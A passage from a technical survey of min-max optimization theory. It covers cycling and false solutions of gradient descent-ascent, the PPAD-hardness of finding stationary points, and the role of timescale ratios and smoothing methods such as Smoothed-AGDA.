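The game's only stationary point is the origin, where both players have their worst local choice. Under the flow, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴, which is positive inside the unit circle (except at the origin) and negative beyond radius √2. Every trajectory that starts away from the origin therefore ends up in the ring between these two radii, which contains no stationary point. By the theorem, alternating GDA, extragradient, optimistic steps, consensus optimization and several other methods almost surely stay bounded without converging if their step sizes are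 small enough.

In ordinary training the loss measures progress, since it falls at every small enough gradient step until the gradient vanishes. Letcher shows that for these games no continuous function bounded below can measure progress this way for a reasonable algorithm with bounded iterates. The function would have to decrease at every step, which is impossible on a cycle.

### Stationary points that are not solutions

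Convergence doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, asked which stationary points can attract GDA and its optimistic version (OGDA). OGDA takes twice the current gradient step and subtracts the previous one. They call a point stable if, for all small enough step sizes, no eigenvalue of the linearized update exceeds 1 in absolute value. From almost every start, GDA avoids converging to unstable points, and so does OGDA if the matrix of second derivatives is invertible everywhere. Their "local min-max" points are the local Nash points defined earlier, and they established the inclusions

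$$\text{local Nash} \;\subset\; \text{GDA-stable} \;\subset\; \text{OGDA-stable}.$$

The first inclusion requires that no eigenvalue of the flow's Jacobian have zero real part. This excludes the origin in the game f(x, y) = xy. The second holds for step sizes below 1/(2L), where L is the smoothness constant.

Their example of a GDA-stable point that isn't a local Nash point is the origin of

$$f(x,y) = -\tfrac{1}{8}x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + \tfrac{6}{10}xy.$$

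The Jacobian at the origin has eigenvalues −0.2 and −0.55, so GDA converges there with small steps. The worst-case loss is 0.055x², so the origin is a local minimax point, as it was for the earlier loss −x² + 4xy − y². GDA therefore converges to a correct solution of the sequential problem.

Exchanging the players' roles gives a false solution. The loss x²/2 + y²/8 + 0.6xy has the same two eigenvalues at the origin, so GDA converges there too, although y = 0 is now the adversary's worst response to x = 0. The loss's strong curvature in x damps the players' joint motion and keeps the adversary from moving away from y = 0.

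Optimistic steps can converge to false solutions that GDA avoids. On x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy, another example from Daskalakis and Panageas, the eigenvalues at the origin are about ±3.87i. GDA spirals outward, while OGDA damps the rotation and converges to the origin, as it does on xy, but here the adversary is again at its worst choice. Converging to more points can also help. In a test on a ten-variable polynomial with a local Nash point at the origin, OGDA reached that point from 87% of 10,000 random starts, against 79.3% for GDA.

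False solutions are easy to overlook. Hsieh and colleagues offer a second game to show how a cycle can block the way to a good point:

$$f(x,y) = x(y-0.45) + \varphi(x) - \varphi(y), \qquad \varphi(z) = \tfrac{1}{4}z^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}z^4 + \tfrac{1}{6}z^6.$$

The game has a stable stationary point near (0.08, 0.41), surrounded by a cycle that repels trajectories. The paper describes this point as a desirable solution that existing algorithms are unlikely to find. The cycle is an obstacle, but the second derivative in y at the point is about +0.37, so the adversary could raise the loss by moving y in either direction. With x fixed there, a new adversary could raise the loss from about −0.03 to 0.27.

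Even a local Nash point can be a false solution in a hidden bilinear game. In matching pennies, suppose the learner's weights are at a local maximum of a, with a = 0.4, and the adversary's are at a local minimum of b, with b = 0.3. The learner would benefit from a higher a and the adversary from a lower b, but neither can get there with a small change of weights. The pair is therefore a local Nash point in the weights, even though a and b are not the equilibrium probabilities. Flokas and colleagues prove that GDA can converge to false equilibria from a set of starts with positive volume, both as a flow and with finite steps. Here the false equilibria come from local optima of the individual networks, and Flokas and colleagues suggest that overparameterization might reduce the problem.

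### A cycle around the only solution

If both players' problems satisfy the PŁ condition, every stationary point is a Nash point, but GDA may not converge even when such a point exists. In *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, Mourrat (2026) constructed a smooth function on a square that satisfies the condition for both players with a common constant. Its only stationary point is a saddle at the origin, yet the GDA flow is periodic from an open set of starting points.

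Near the origin, before a final rescaling, the function is γx²/2 + xy − γy²/2 with γ ≈ 0.253, and the flow spirals in. Farther out, Mourrat bent the level lines of f so that the flow conserves

$$E(x,y) = |x+\alpha y|^4 + |y-\alpha x|^4, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt2-1.$$

Along the GDA flow, E stays constant wherever

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial x}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y} = 0.$$

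This equation determines the level lines of f but not the values on them. The curves of constant E are rounded squares around the origin, and the flow goes around them forever.

The PŁ condition is too weak to prevent cycling. On a bounded interval, a smooth nonconstant function satisfies it for minimization exactly when its curvature is positive wherever its slope is zero. For every fixed y, the learner's slope is zero at a single point, where the curvature is positive, and the adversary's problem has the corresponding property for every fixed x, so both satisfy the condition. Away from these points, the condition restricts the game so little that the coupling between the players can still make them rotate.

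Strong convexity for the learner doesn't guarantee convergence either. Replacing f with e^{βf}/β multiplies both gradients by the same positive factor, so the trajectories follow the same paths at a different speed. For a large enough β, the new function is strongly convex in x and still satisfies PŁ in y.

The flow does converge if it starts close enough to the saddle. This is true for this function and, with mild exceptions, for any other that satisfies PŁ for both players. The counterexample covers only continuous time. Its cycles form a continuous family that doesn't attract nearby trajectories, so finite steps might drift across them. Mourrat expects the result to hold for discrete GDA but hasn't proved it. The counterexample doesn't contradict the known convergence proofs for PŁ games, which assume that one player moves much faster than the other.

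### How strongly the players interact

Whether a nonlinear game cycles also depends on the size of the coupling between the players. Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, worked this out for the proximal point method. From (x_k, y_k), each step solves a regularized min-max problem exactly:

$$\min_u \max_v \; f(u,v) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\|u-x_k\|^2 - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\|v-y_k\|^2.$$

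A larger η means a shorter step. The method is usually too expensive to run, but extragradient and optimistic steps approximate it.

With weak interaction, the problem nearly separates into a minimization and a maximization, and the method converges to a nearby stationary point from a suitable start. With strong interaction, it converges to a stationary point from any start. With moderate interaction, it may cycle or diverge. Grimmer and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable game in which each player has a nonconvex term and the coupling is Axy. As A grows, four locally attracting stationary points are replaced by one globally attracting cycle, and then by one globally attracting stationary point. Extragradient behaves similarly on this game.

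A quadratic shows why the coupling matters:

$$f(x,y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + Axy + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2.$$

With A = 1, this is Letcher's zero-sum game near the origin. The flow's eigenvalues are 1 ± Ai, and for η above 1 each proximal step divides the distance from the origin by

$$\sqrt{\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\eta}\right)^2 + \tfrac{A^2}{\eta^2}}.$$

At η = 3, the distance grows by about 34% per step if A = 1 and shrinks by about 17% if A = 3. The method damps rotation, and when the rotation is strong enough, this damping outweighs the outward push from the players' own curvatures. GDA has no such damping and moves away from the origin for every A.

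The method converges only if A² is greater than 2η − 1, so for any fixed A it fails once the steps are short enough. Global convergence under strong interaction is therefore consistent with the theorems of Letcher and of Hsieh and colleagues, which concern small steps. However, the origin of this quadratic is the worst local choice for both players, so a method that converges there avoids the cycle but reaches a false solution.

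## How hard it is to find a local solution

Letcher's impossibility theorems apply to algorithms that avoid strict maxima. An algorithm that may stop at any stationary point, even one that isn't a solution, has an easier task. In Letcher's zero-sum game, it could return the origin. With many variables, even this easier task can take an impractical amount of computing time.

In the version that complexity theorists study, each player controls d variables between 0 and 1, so the permitted region is a hypercube, and the loss f is smooth. The task is to find a pair (x, y) such that

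$$-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i'-x_i) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}\,(y_i'-y_i) \le \varepsilon$$

for every coordinate i and all x_i' and y_i' in [0, 1]. In other words, if slopes stayed constant, no player could gain more than ε by moving one of its variables. Away from the walls of the hypercube, both gradients must be almost zero. At a wall, the slope may be large if it pushes the variable into the wall.

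This allowance for walls ensures that a solution exists. A GDA step followed by projection is a continuous map from the hypercube to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, meaning a point that the map doesn't move. The fixed points are exactly the pairs that satisfy the conditions with ε = 0. If the gradients had to be small at the walls too, there might be no solution, and *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

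Stationarity is a weak criterion. The loss (x − y)², where the learner controls x and the adversary controls y, has no Nash point, because the learner gains by moving x to y and the adversary gains by moving y away from x. Yet every pair with x = y is stationary. At x = y = ½ the loss is 0, but the adversary could raise it to ¼ by moving y to 0 or 1. The hardness theorems are therefore about finding any stationary point, good or bad.

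### Why minimization is easier

Gradient descent finds approximate stationary points quickly because the loss measures progress. If a loss with smoothness constant L takes values between −B and B, a step of size 1/L lowers it by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). As long as the gradient is longer than ε, each step lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2L), and the total decrease can't exceed 2B. Gradient descent therefore needs at most 4BL/ε² steps. For B = 1, L = 10 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 400,000 steps, regardless of the number of variables. Projected gradient descent has a similar guarantee on a hypercube.

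A min-max loss doesn't measure progress toward a solution the way a loss does in minimization. Daskalakis and colleagues illustrate the difference with long paths on which each move benefits the player that makes it. If both players were minimizing the same loss, its value would fall at every move and show how far along the path they were. When the players are opposed, the loss can alternate between the same few values along the whole path, so it doesn't show how far away the end is.

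### PPAD and the End-of-the-Line problem

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, although the proof that one exists gives no fast way to find it. Its defining problem is End-of-the-Line, which uses a directed graph whose vertices are all strings of N bits. Two circuits compute a proposed successor S(u) and predecessor P(u) for each string u. An arrow leads from u to v if S(u) = v and P(v) = u. Every vertex has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated vertices.

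The all-zero string has an arrow out but none in, so a path starts there. Because the graph is finite, this path must end. The task is to find its end, or either end of any other path. Following the arrows eventually leads to the end, but for N = 100 there are about 10³⁰ vertices, and the path may pass through a large share of them. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the circuits.

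A problem belongs to PPAD if a polynomial-time translation turns it into End-of-the-Line. It is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line translates into it, and PPAD-complete if both are true. Approximating Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete, and so is approximating Nash equilibria of general games. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that the min-max problem belongs to PPAD, using the fact that its solutions are fixed points of a GDA step. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one PPAD-hard problem would yield one for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has ruled it out, and assuming that none exists is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

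### From joint to independent constraints

Daskalakis and colleagues also proved that the min-max problem is PPAD-hard, but only for joint constraints, where the values open to one player depend on the other's choice. The problem remains hard even if 1/ε, the smoothness constant and the bound on the gradient grow only polynomially with d. They also showed, without relying on any unproven assumption, that any algorithm that can only evaluate f and its gradient needs a number of evaluations exponential in at least one of these quantities or in d.

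GANs and adversarial training have independent constraints. The permitted size of a perturbation, for example, doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) extends PPAD-hardness to this case, and in particular to the hypercube.

The proofs for joint constraints use a loss of the form F(x)·(x − y) and require x and y to be nearly equal. The function F is one for which it is PPAD-hard to find a point z with

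$$F(z)\cdot(z'-z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all permitted } z',$$

a problem known as a variational inequality. The learner's gradient is F(x) plus an error proportional to x − y. The constraint keeps this error small, so a stationary pair gives an approximate solution z.

Without the constraint, the loss would have to keep x and y close together. Hardness proofs for general games do this through imitation. One player's loss falls as x approaches F(y), and the other's falls as y approaches x. In a min-max problem the players have opposite losses, so a term that rewards one player for being close rewards the other for moving away.

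Penalizing the distance between the players' variables doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each player has one variable, x and y respectively, and F = 1, so the only solution of the variational inequality is z = 0. With the loss (x − y) + 10(x − y)², both gradients are zero at y = x + 0.05 for every x.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni let the two players' variables differ and use the distance between them to store information. They start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about a circuit that may contain loops. The task is to label each node 0, 1 or undecided so that every gate works correctly. In the min-max problem, each node has its own block of variables for each player. A large distance between the two blocks represents 1 and a small distance represents 0.

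For each node q, the loss contains a term s_q H_q. The factor s_q is the value that the gate should output at q, computed from the distances at its inputs, and H_q is a loss of the older form F(x)·(x − y) with a linear F. If s_q is 0, the term vanishes and the remaining terms keep the blocks together at any solution, so the node correctly represents 0. If s_q is 1, either the blocks are far apart and the node correctly represents 1, or some of the variables solve the variational inequality, as in the older proofs. Solving that inequality is also PPAD-hard. Any solution of the min-max problem therefore solves one of two hard problems, both of which Bernasconi and Castiglioni construct from the same End-of-the-Line instance.

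The distance at q also affects the gates that take q as an input, which adds an unwanted term to the gradients, proportional to Δ_q(x − y) for some number Δ_q. To handle this, the proof uses n copies of each node's variables and adds a penalty M_i‖x_i − y_i‖² to the i-th copy, where the coefficients M_i are evenly spaced from negative to positive values. In a few copies, M_i nearly cancels Δ_q. In the others, one of the players could gain by closing the gap between x_i and y_i, so at any solution the gap is at most about 1/|M_i + Δ_q|. The sum of the gaps over all copies therefore grows only like log n, and so does Δ_q. The range of the M_i grows in proportion to n, so for large enough n some copies always cancel the unwanted term.

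### What the theorem implies for trained networks

Unless PPAD = P, no algorithm can find an approximate stationary point of every smooth min-max problem in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and the constants of the loss. So any guarantee that an optimizer is efficient has to exclude some losses.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni present hardness as a more fundamental reason for the difficulties with GANs and adversarial training. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show that the losses of real networks are among the hard ones. The hard losses in the proof encode circuits, and they use more than 10¹⁹ copies of each node's variables and a tolerance ε below 10⁻⁴². A more careful proof might make these numbers less extreme, but it is still unknown whether the problem remains hard when ε and the other constants are fixed and only the dimension grows. Ordinary networks also train well even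 though finding an approximate global minimum is NP-hard in the worst case.

Cycling does not mean that a problem is hard. GDA fails on xy, whose solution is obvious. When the adversary's problem is concave, as in group DRO, polynomial-time methods exist even though the learner's problem is nonconvex.

So far, the bound on gradient evaluations has been proved only for joint constraints. With independent constraints, an algorithm might therefore need only a few evaluations, but the computation between them would still take too long in the worst case.

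### An algorithm that follows the line

Hardness limits the speed of an algorithm but doesn't prevent it from converging eventually. *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that reaches a solution from a fixed starting point, under three assumptions about the loss. The method starts at the corner of the hypercube where all variables are zero and deals with the variables in order. A variable is satisfied if its player's slope is zero or pushes it into a wall of the hypercube. In stage i, the method follows a curve along which the earlier variables stay satisfied. Once variable i is satisfied too, the next stage begins. If the curve runs into a wall first, the method changes which variables it holds at zero slope or returns to an earlier stage. The number of satisfied variables can therefore fall, and no known quantity improves steadily.

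The convergence proof uses the same argument as End-of-the-Line. Each point where a stage can begin leads to at most one other such point, and because the motion is reversible, at most one other leads to it. The starting corner has a successor but no predecessor, so the path never returns to a point it has already visited. Only finitely many such points exist, so the path must end, and it can end only at a solution.

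The convergence theorem guarantees that the method finishes in finite time but gives no polynomial rate, and the path may be very long. The method finds its direction by solving linear equations in the second derivatives of f. For a network with a million weights, the full matrix of second derivatives has 10¹² entries. The theorem also assumes that certain blocks of this matrix are invertible and not close to singular. The loss xy violates this assumption because its second derivative in x alone is zero. Adding a little curvature for each player would fix this.

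The paper's main experiments have only two variables. In one experiment, the loss near the origin is approximately −5x² + 6xy − y². GDA and extragradient ended in a limit cycle, while *STay-ON-the-Ridge* went almost directly to the origin. As with the earlier loss −x² + 4xy − y², the origin is a local minimax point but not a local Nash point. The method's guarantee covers only the first-order conditions, so in other games it may stop at a point that meets those conditions but isn't a solution.

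### Conditions that make the problem tractable

Algorithms are guaranteed to find a local solution efficiently only under conditions that exclude the hard losses. One is the PŁ condition, which requires every stationary point of the adversary's problem to be globally optimal, a requirement that recent work relaxes. Weak Minty conditions instead compare the gradients at every point with a single reference solution.

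Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for nonconvex—nonconcave minimax problems under a local Kurdyka—Łojasiewicz condition*, require an inequality of the PŁ type only where the adversary is already close to its best reply. Without constraints, and with a differentiable Φ, their condition is

$$C\,\big(\Phi(x)-f(x,y)\big)^{\theta} \le \|\nabla_y f(x,y)\| \quad \text{whenever} \quad 0 < \Phi(x)-f(x,y) \le \gamma\,\|\nabla\Phi(x)\|^{\sigma}.$$

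The exponent θ is at least ½ and less than 1. If the inequality held for all y with θ = ½, it would be the PŁ condition. Here the adversary may have poor stationary points, as long as they lie outside the margin on the right. The margin can shrink as the learner approaches a stationary point of Φ.

Their example is the loss

$$-(1-y^2)^2 + x(1-y^2)^3 + \tfrac12(x-1)^2 - x, \qquad 1\le x\le 2,\; -1\le y\le 1.$$

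At y = 1 the adversary's slope is zero, but moving to y = 0 would raise the loss by x − 1, so the PŁ condition fails. The local condition holds where the loss is within (x − 1)/2 of its maximum over y. This margin shrinks to zero as x approaches 1, where the worst-case loss, (x − 1)²/2 − 1, reaches its minimum.

The method runs gradient ascent from the adversary's previous position until the adversary is close enough to its best reply, and then moves the learner. Lu and Wang's bound on the number of gradient evaluations depends heavily on θ. With σ = 1, it grows like 1/ε² for θ = ½, ignoring logarithmic factors, but like 1/ε¹⁰ for θ = ¾. In *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization* (Lu and Wang, 2025), they obtain the same exponents for adversaries with more complicated constraints. They also note that for any fixed x, a broad class of losses satisfies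 some local condition of this kind. The assumption is demanding because the same constants must work for every x and the margin must not shrink too fast.

Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, point out that Lu and Wang's method needs a nearly optimal reply at the start. Their own method doesn't, because it constructs the missing measure of progress. For a constant p larger than L, they define

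$$\mathcal{G}(x,y) = \max_v \left\{ f(x,v) - \tfrac{p}{2}\|v-y\|^2 \right\} - f(x,y).$$

𝒢 is the most the adversary could gain by moving, after subtracting a penalty for the distance moved. The inner maximization is easy to solve because it is strongly concave, and 𝒢 is zero exactly where the adversary's gradient is zero. The method runs gradient descent on f + ρ𝒢 in both x and y, with a large fixed ρ, so ordinary minimization replaces the min-max problem.

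For this to work, every stationary point of f + ρ𝒢 must also be a stationary point of f. Dong and colleagues ensure this with a local inverse-Lipschitz condition, which requires that, near the adversary's stationary points, moving from y to the maximizing v changes the adversary's gradient by at least a fixed multiple of the distance moved. This condition holds if f_yy has no zero eigenvalue at those stationary points. The points where f + ρ𝒢 is low must also lie in a bounded region. Under these conditions, the method finds a point where both gradients are smaller than ε in about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. This is the same rate as for nonconvex minimization.

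The condition allows the adversary's stationary point to be a saddle or even a minimum. In one example that satisfies it, the origin is stationary with a loss of 0, although the adversary could raise the loss to 12.5. Dong and colleagues also tested the method on

$$f(x,y) = -\tfrac12 x^2 + x(y_1+2y_2) + \tfrac12 y_1^2 - \tfrac12 y_2^2.$$

It reached the origin after 14,586 gradient evaluations, while GDA diverged with all three pairs of step sizes tested. But the adversary can raise this loss without limit by increasing y₁, so the worst-case loss is infinite for every x.

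## Letting the adversary learn faster

Lowering the worst-case loss Φ by gradient descent requires its gradient, which by Danskin's theorem is the gradient of f at the adversary's best response. GDA instead uses the gradient at the adversary's current position. The two gradients are nearly equal if the adversary stays close to its best response, and the simplest way to keep it there is to raise the timescale ratio τ = η_y/η_x. The learner then approximately descends Φ, and the min-max problem behaves much like ordinary minimization.

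The loss −x² + 4xy − y² shows how this works. Its worst-case loss is 3x², so the origin is the correct solution, but simultaneous GDA with equal steps spirals away from it. With ratio τ, the flow is

$$\dot x = 2x - 4y, \qquad \dot y = \tau\,(4x - 2y).$$

The flow's Jacobian has trace 2 − 2τ and determinant 12τ. The origin attracts the flow if the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. The determinant is positive for every τ > 0, so the origin is attracting when τ > 1. The learner's curvature pushes outward at rate 2 and the adversary's curvature pulls inward at rate 2τ, so a faster adversary adds more damping.

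At τ = 4, the eigenvalues are about −3 ± 6.24i, and simultaneous GDA converges for any learner step below 6/48 = 1/8. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with a learner step of 1/16, the learner first moves away from 0, to 1.125, because the adversary hasn't moved yet. The adversary moves to 1 in the same step, and the learner heads back toward 0 from the second step on.

At τ = 100, the eigenvalues are about −6.3 and −192. The first is close to −6, the rate at which gradient descent on 3x² would converge. The second corresponds to the adversary and limits the learner's step to about 0.01. A higher ratio makes the learner's path more like descent on Φ but requires shorter steps.

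### How far the adversary may lag

For a strongly concave adversary, a rough calculation puts the ratio of the adversary's step size to the learner's at about κ². When the learner moves, the best response moves at most κ times as far. An ascent step of size 1/ℓ closes at least about 1/κ of the adversary's remaining distance to the best response, so its lag settles at no more than about κ² times the length of a learner step. The lag changes the learner's gradient by at most ℓ times the size of the lag. This error stays smaller than the gradient if the learner's step size is below roughly 1/(κ²ℓ), which is 1/κ² of the adversary's.

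Lin and colleagues proved that GDA with such a ratio finds a point where the gradient of Φ is smaller than ε in about κ²/ε² steps. Earlier guarantees relied on an inner loop that nearly solved the adversary's problem before every learner step. With a single ascent step, the adversary may at times be far from its best response, and the learner's step may then not decrease Φ. Their proof treats the adversary as maximizing a concave function that changes slowly.

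A faster adversary also restores something that min-max problems otherwise lack, a quantity that measures progress. Doan (2021), in *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, used

$$V = \big[\Phi(x) - \min \Phi\big] + c\,\big[\Phi(x) - f(x,y)\big]$$

for the flow, where c is a small positive constant. The second bracket is the learner's exploitability. The adversary's ascent shrinks it, while the learner's motion can raise it only in proportion to the learner's speed. If both players' problems satisfy the PŁ condition and a global Nash point exists, V falls exponentially once the adversary is fast enough. In Doan's proof the ratio is ten times the square of a condition number.

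If the adversary's problem is concave without being strongly concave, no finite κ exists and the required ratio depends on the accuracy. Take f(x, y) = xy with y between −1 and 1, so that Φ(x) = |x|. From a distant start, the adversary reaches y = 1 or −1 and the learner moves toward 0. It then overshoots, and the flow settles into the ellipse

$$\tau x^2 + y^2 = 1.$$

The learner keeps swinging between −1/√τ and 1/√τ, so staying within 0.01 of the solution requires a ratio τ of 10,000. Without the limits on y, this is the bilinear game, on which GDA does not converge at any ratio.

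For concave adversaries with a bounded range, Lin and colleagues' bound for GDA is about 1/ε⁶ steps with exact gradients and 1/ε⁸ with noisy ones. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves that a broad class of gradient methods needs at least order 1/ε³ evaluations with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with noisy ones. The best known methods match these lower bounds up to a logarithmic factor. At ε = 0.1 with exact gradients, ignoring constants, the lower bound is a thousand evaluations and GDA's bound is a million.

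### The threshold near a solution

Jin and colleagues showed that, as the ratio goes to infinity, the stationary points that attract GDA are exactly the local minimax points that pass the second-derivative test. An infinite ratio can't be used in practice, but Fiez and Ratliff (2020) proved in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that a finite one is enough. Each of these points has a threshold ratio τ* above which it always attracts the flow, and also attracts GDA if the steps are small enough. A false solution that attracts at equal speeds becomes unstable above some finite ratio if its second derivatives are nondegenerate. Local Nash points that pass their own second-derivative test attract at every ratio.

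The earlier false solution at the origin of x²/2 + y²/8 + 0.6xy is an example. When y learns τ times as fast as x, the Jacobian there has trace τ/4 − 1, so the origin attracts the flow when both learn at the same speed but repels it once τ exceeds 4.

In general, as τ grows, one group of eigenvalues approaches the negated curvatures of Φ, as with the −6 in the quadratic example. The other group grows in proportion to τ, and the adversary's curvature determines its signs. Both groups are negative only at a local minimax point.

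Fiez and Ratliff compute τ* from the second derivatives at the stationary point. That point is unknown before training, so the formula can't provide a learning rate in advance. The result also doesn't establish whether training gets near a solution.

The size of the threshold depends on κ. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, used the loss

$$f(x,y) = -\tfrac{L}{2}x^2 + Lxy - \tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2.$$

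The Jacobian of gradient descent-ascent (GDA) has trace L − τμ, where τ is the ratio of the adversary's learning rate to the learner's, so the origin attracts only if τ is greater than κ = L/μ. Ordinary gradient descent would minimize the worst-case loss, L(κ − 1)x²/2, but GDA fails at any ratio up to κ, however small the steps.

Li and colleagues also proved that a ratio of 2κ is always enough near a local minimax point that passes the test. Above 2κ, the bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to the ratio. For κ = 100, using a ratio of κ² = 10,000 instead of 200 makes the bound 50 times larger. At 2κ, GDA needs about as many steps as gradient descent on Φ. The estimate of κ² is higher because it allows for the adversary's lag doing the learner as much harm as possible at every step. Near a solution the loss is almost quadratic, and the eigenvalues determine exactly how much harm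 the lag can do.

### Why κ² is necessary for PŁ adversaries

Away from a solution, a ratio of κ may be too low. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, considers adversaries whose objectives satisfy the PŁ condition but need not be concave. For any fixed ratio below a certain multiple of κ² and any non-increasing step sizes, Ha constructs a game in which the gradient of Φ stays large throughout training, even though Φ is a strongly convex quadratic and training uses exact gradients.

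The construction starts from the loss

$$\sqrt2\,u\cdot a - \|a\|^2,$$

where the learner controls u and the adversary a, with two variables each. Its worst-case loss is ‖u‖²/2, and the term −‖a‖² damps the rotation, so the flow converges. Ha gives the adversary further variables b and subtracts a term ½‖R(a, b)‖². For every a, some b makes R zero, so Φ doesn't change. But along one circular path the gradient of this term cancels the damping, and with equal step sizes GDA stays near an attracting cycle around the solution.

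The factor κ² then comes from stretching the adversary's variables by √τ relative to the learner's, which turns equal step sizes into step sizes with ratio τ. This divides the adversary's curvature by τ but the coupling between the players by only √τ. Because the loss is linear in u, the coupling determines the smoothness constant, so κ grows like √τ and the same cycle appears at a ratio of order κ². This game can't be concave for the adversary, because the flow would then converge. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a strongly concave adversary ever needs a ratio above order κ.

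When the ratio τ exceeds κ², the learner moves so slowly that, with exact gradients, the number of steps in Ha's hard cases grows in proportion to τ. With noisy gradients, random errors also displace the adversary, and the learner responds to the displaced adversary before the adversary recovers. The resulting error in x takes about τ/κ² times as long to disappear as to form. A higher ratio makes each such error smaller but longer lasting.

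Combining these cases, Ha shows that stochastic GDA needs

$$\frac{\kappa^2 \ell \Delta}{\varepsilon^2}\left(1 + \frac{\kappa^2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

steps in the worst case, up to constant factors, even with the best fixed ratio. Here Δ is how far Φ starts above its minimum and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. Known upper bounds match this, so a sharper analysis of the same algorithm can't improve it. The proof doesn't cover step sizes that rise and fall, or negative ones like those of Shugart and Altschuler.

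### Smoothed-AGDA

Smoothed alternating GDA (Smoothed-AGDA) gets a better rate by holding back the learner in a different way. Zhang and co-workers introduced it in 2020 for concave adversaries, and Yang, Orvieto and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity*, analyzed it for PŁ adversaries. The method adds a third variable z, which follows the learner slowly, and a penalty on the distance between x and z:

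$$\begin{aligned}
x_{t+1} &= x_t - \eta_x\big[\nabla_x f(x_t,y_t) + p\,(x_t - z_t)\big],\\
y_{t+1} &= y_t + \eta_y \nabla_y f(x_{t+1},y_t),\\
z_{t+1} &= z_t + \beta\,(x_{t+1} - z_t).
\end{aligned}$$

With p = 2ℓ, the penalty makes the learner's problem strongly convex for any fixed z. The players then no longer need very different step sizes. *High-probability complexity guarantees for nonconvex minimax problems* (2024) describes the method as an inexact proximal point method. Unlike the proximal point method discussed earlier, it penalizes only the learner's movement and takes one gradient step per player instead of solving each regularized problem.

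On −x² + 4xy − y² with p = 8, the regularized loss is

$$-x^2 + 4xy - y^2 + 4(x-z)^2.$$

The learner's curvature is now +6, so for fixed z the players converge when they learn at equal speeds. They settle at x = 4z/7, which minimizes 3x² + 4(x − z)². As z moves toward x, this point moves too, and all three variables approach 0.

In Yang and colleagues' theorem with exact gradients, the learner's step is 1/(3ℓ) and the adversary's is 1/(144ℓ), so the learner's step is longer. The slow variable is now z, whose rate β is proportional to 1/κ. The method needs order κ/ε² steps with exact gradients, and order κ²/ε⁴ with noisy ones when ε is small. For κ = 100, these bounds are 100 and 10,000 times lower than those for stochastic GDA, ignoring constants. Ha cites a 2026 lower bound by Pan and Li, which implies that no first-order method can improve on κ/ε² for this class of problems.

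The noisy rate is for finding a point where both players' gradients are small. Turning that into a point where the gradient of Φ is small takes up to κ⁵σ²/ε² further samples. This is negligible only if ε is below about κ^(−3/2) in suitable units, or a thousandth for κ = 100.

The experiments are small. In one, a GAN whose generator had only two parameters learned a one-dimensional normal distribution. Smoothed-AGDA converged faster than carefully tuned alternating GDA and was competitive with the adaptive optimizers Adam and RMSprop. When the generator was a network with five hidden neurons, RMSprop did slightly better than Smoothed-AGDA. Yang and colleagues used β = 0.9 in the two-parameter test, far above the tiny value in the theorem, so the results don't confirm the theory's explanation.

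### Ratios in practice

GAN researchers used different learning rates for the two networks before most of this theory existed. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), by Heusel and colleagues, gives the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates and proves that training converges to a local Nash point. The proof covers GANs that aren't zero-sum, but it assumes that the discriminator converges to a minimum of its loss when the generator is fixed, and that the generator then converges to a minimum of its own loss against that discriminator. The origin of −x² + 4xy − y² fails the second assumption, because the learner's loss has no minimum there when the adversary is fixed.

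The rule became popular, and Lin and colleagues credit it with reducing limit cycles in experiments. Fiez and Ratliff later trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a dataset of faces. Tuning the ratio together with a gradient penalty and weight averaging significantly improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of image quality. They found a tradeoff between the ratio and the penalty, so the improvement can't be attributed to the ratio alone.

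Equal learning rates can work too. Li and colleagues trained a GAN with a gradient penalty on MNIST and CIFAR10 and obtained recognizable images, using simultaneous GDA with a learning rate of 0.001 for both players. Theory suggests this is because the adversary's damping can be enough at any ratio of learning rates, as it is for the earlier loss xy − 0.05y². Fiez and Ratliff prove a similar local result for zero-sum GANs with a gradient penalty, assuming, among other things, that the generator can match the data. Li and colleagues also cite evidence from Farnia and Ozdaglar that smaller ratios can improve generalization.

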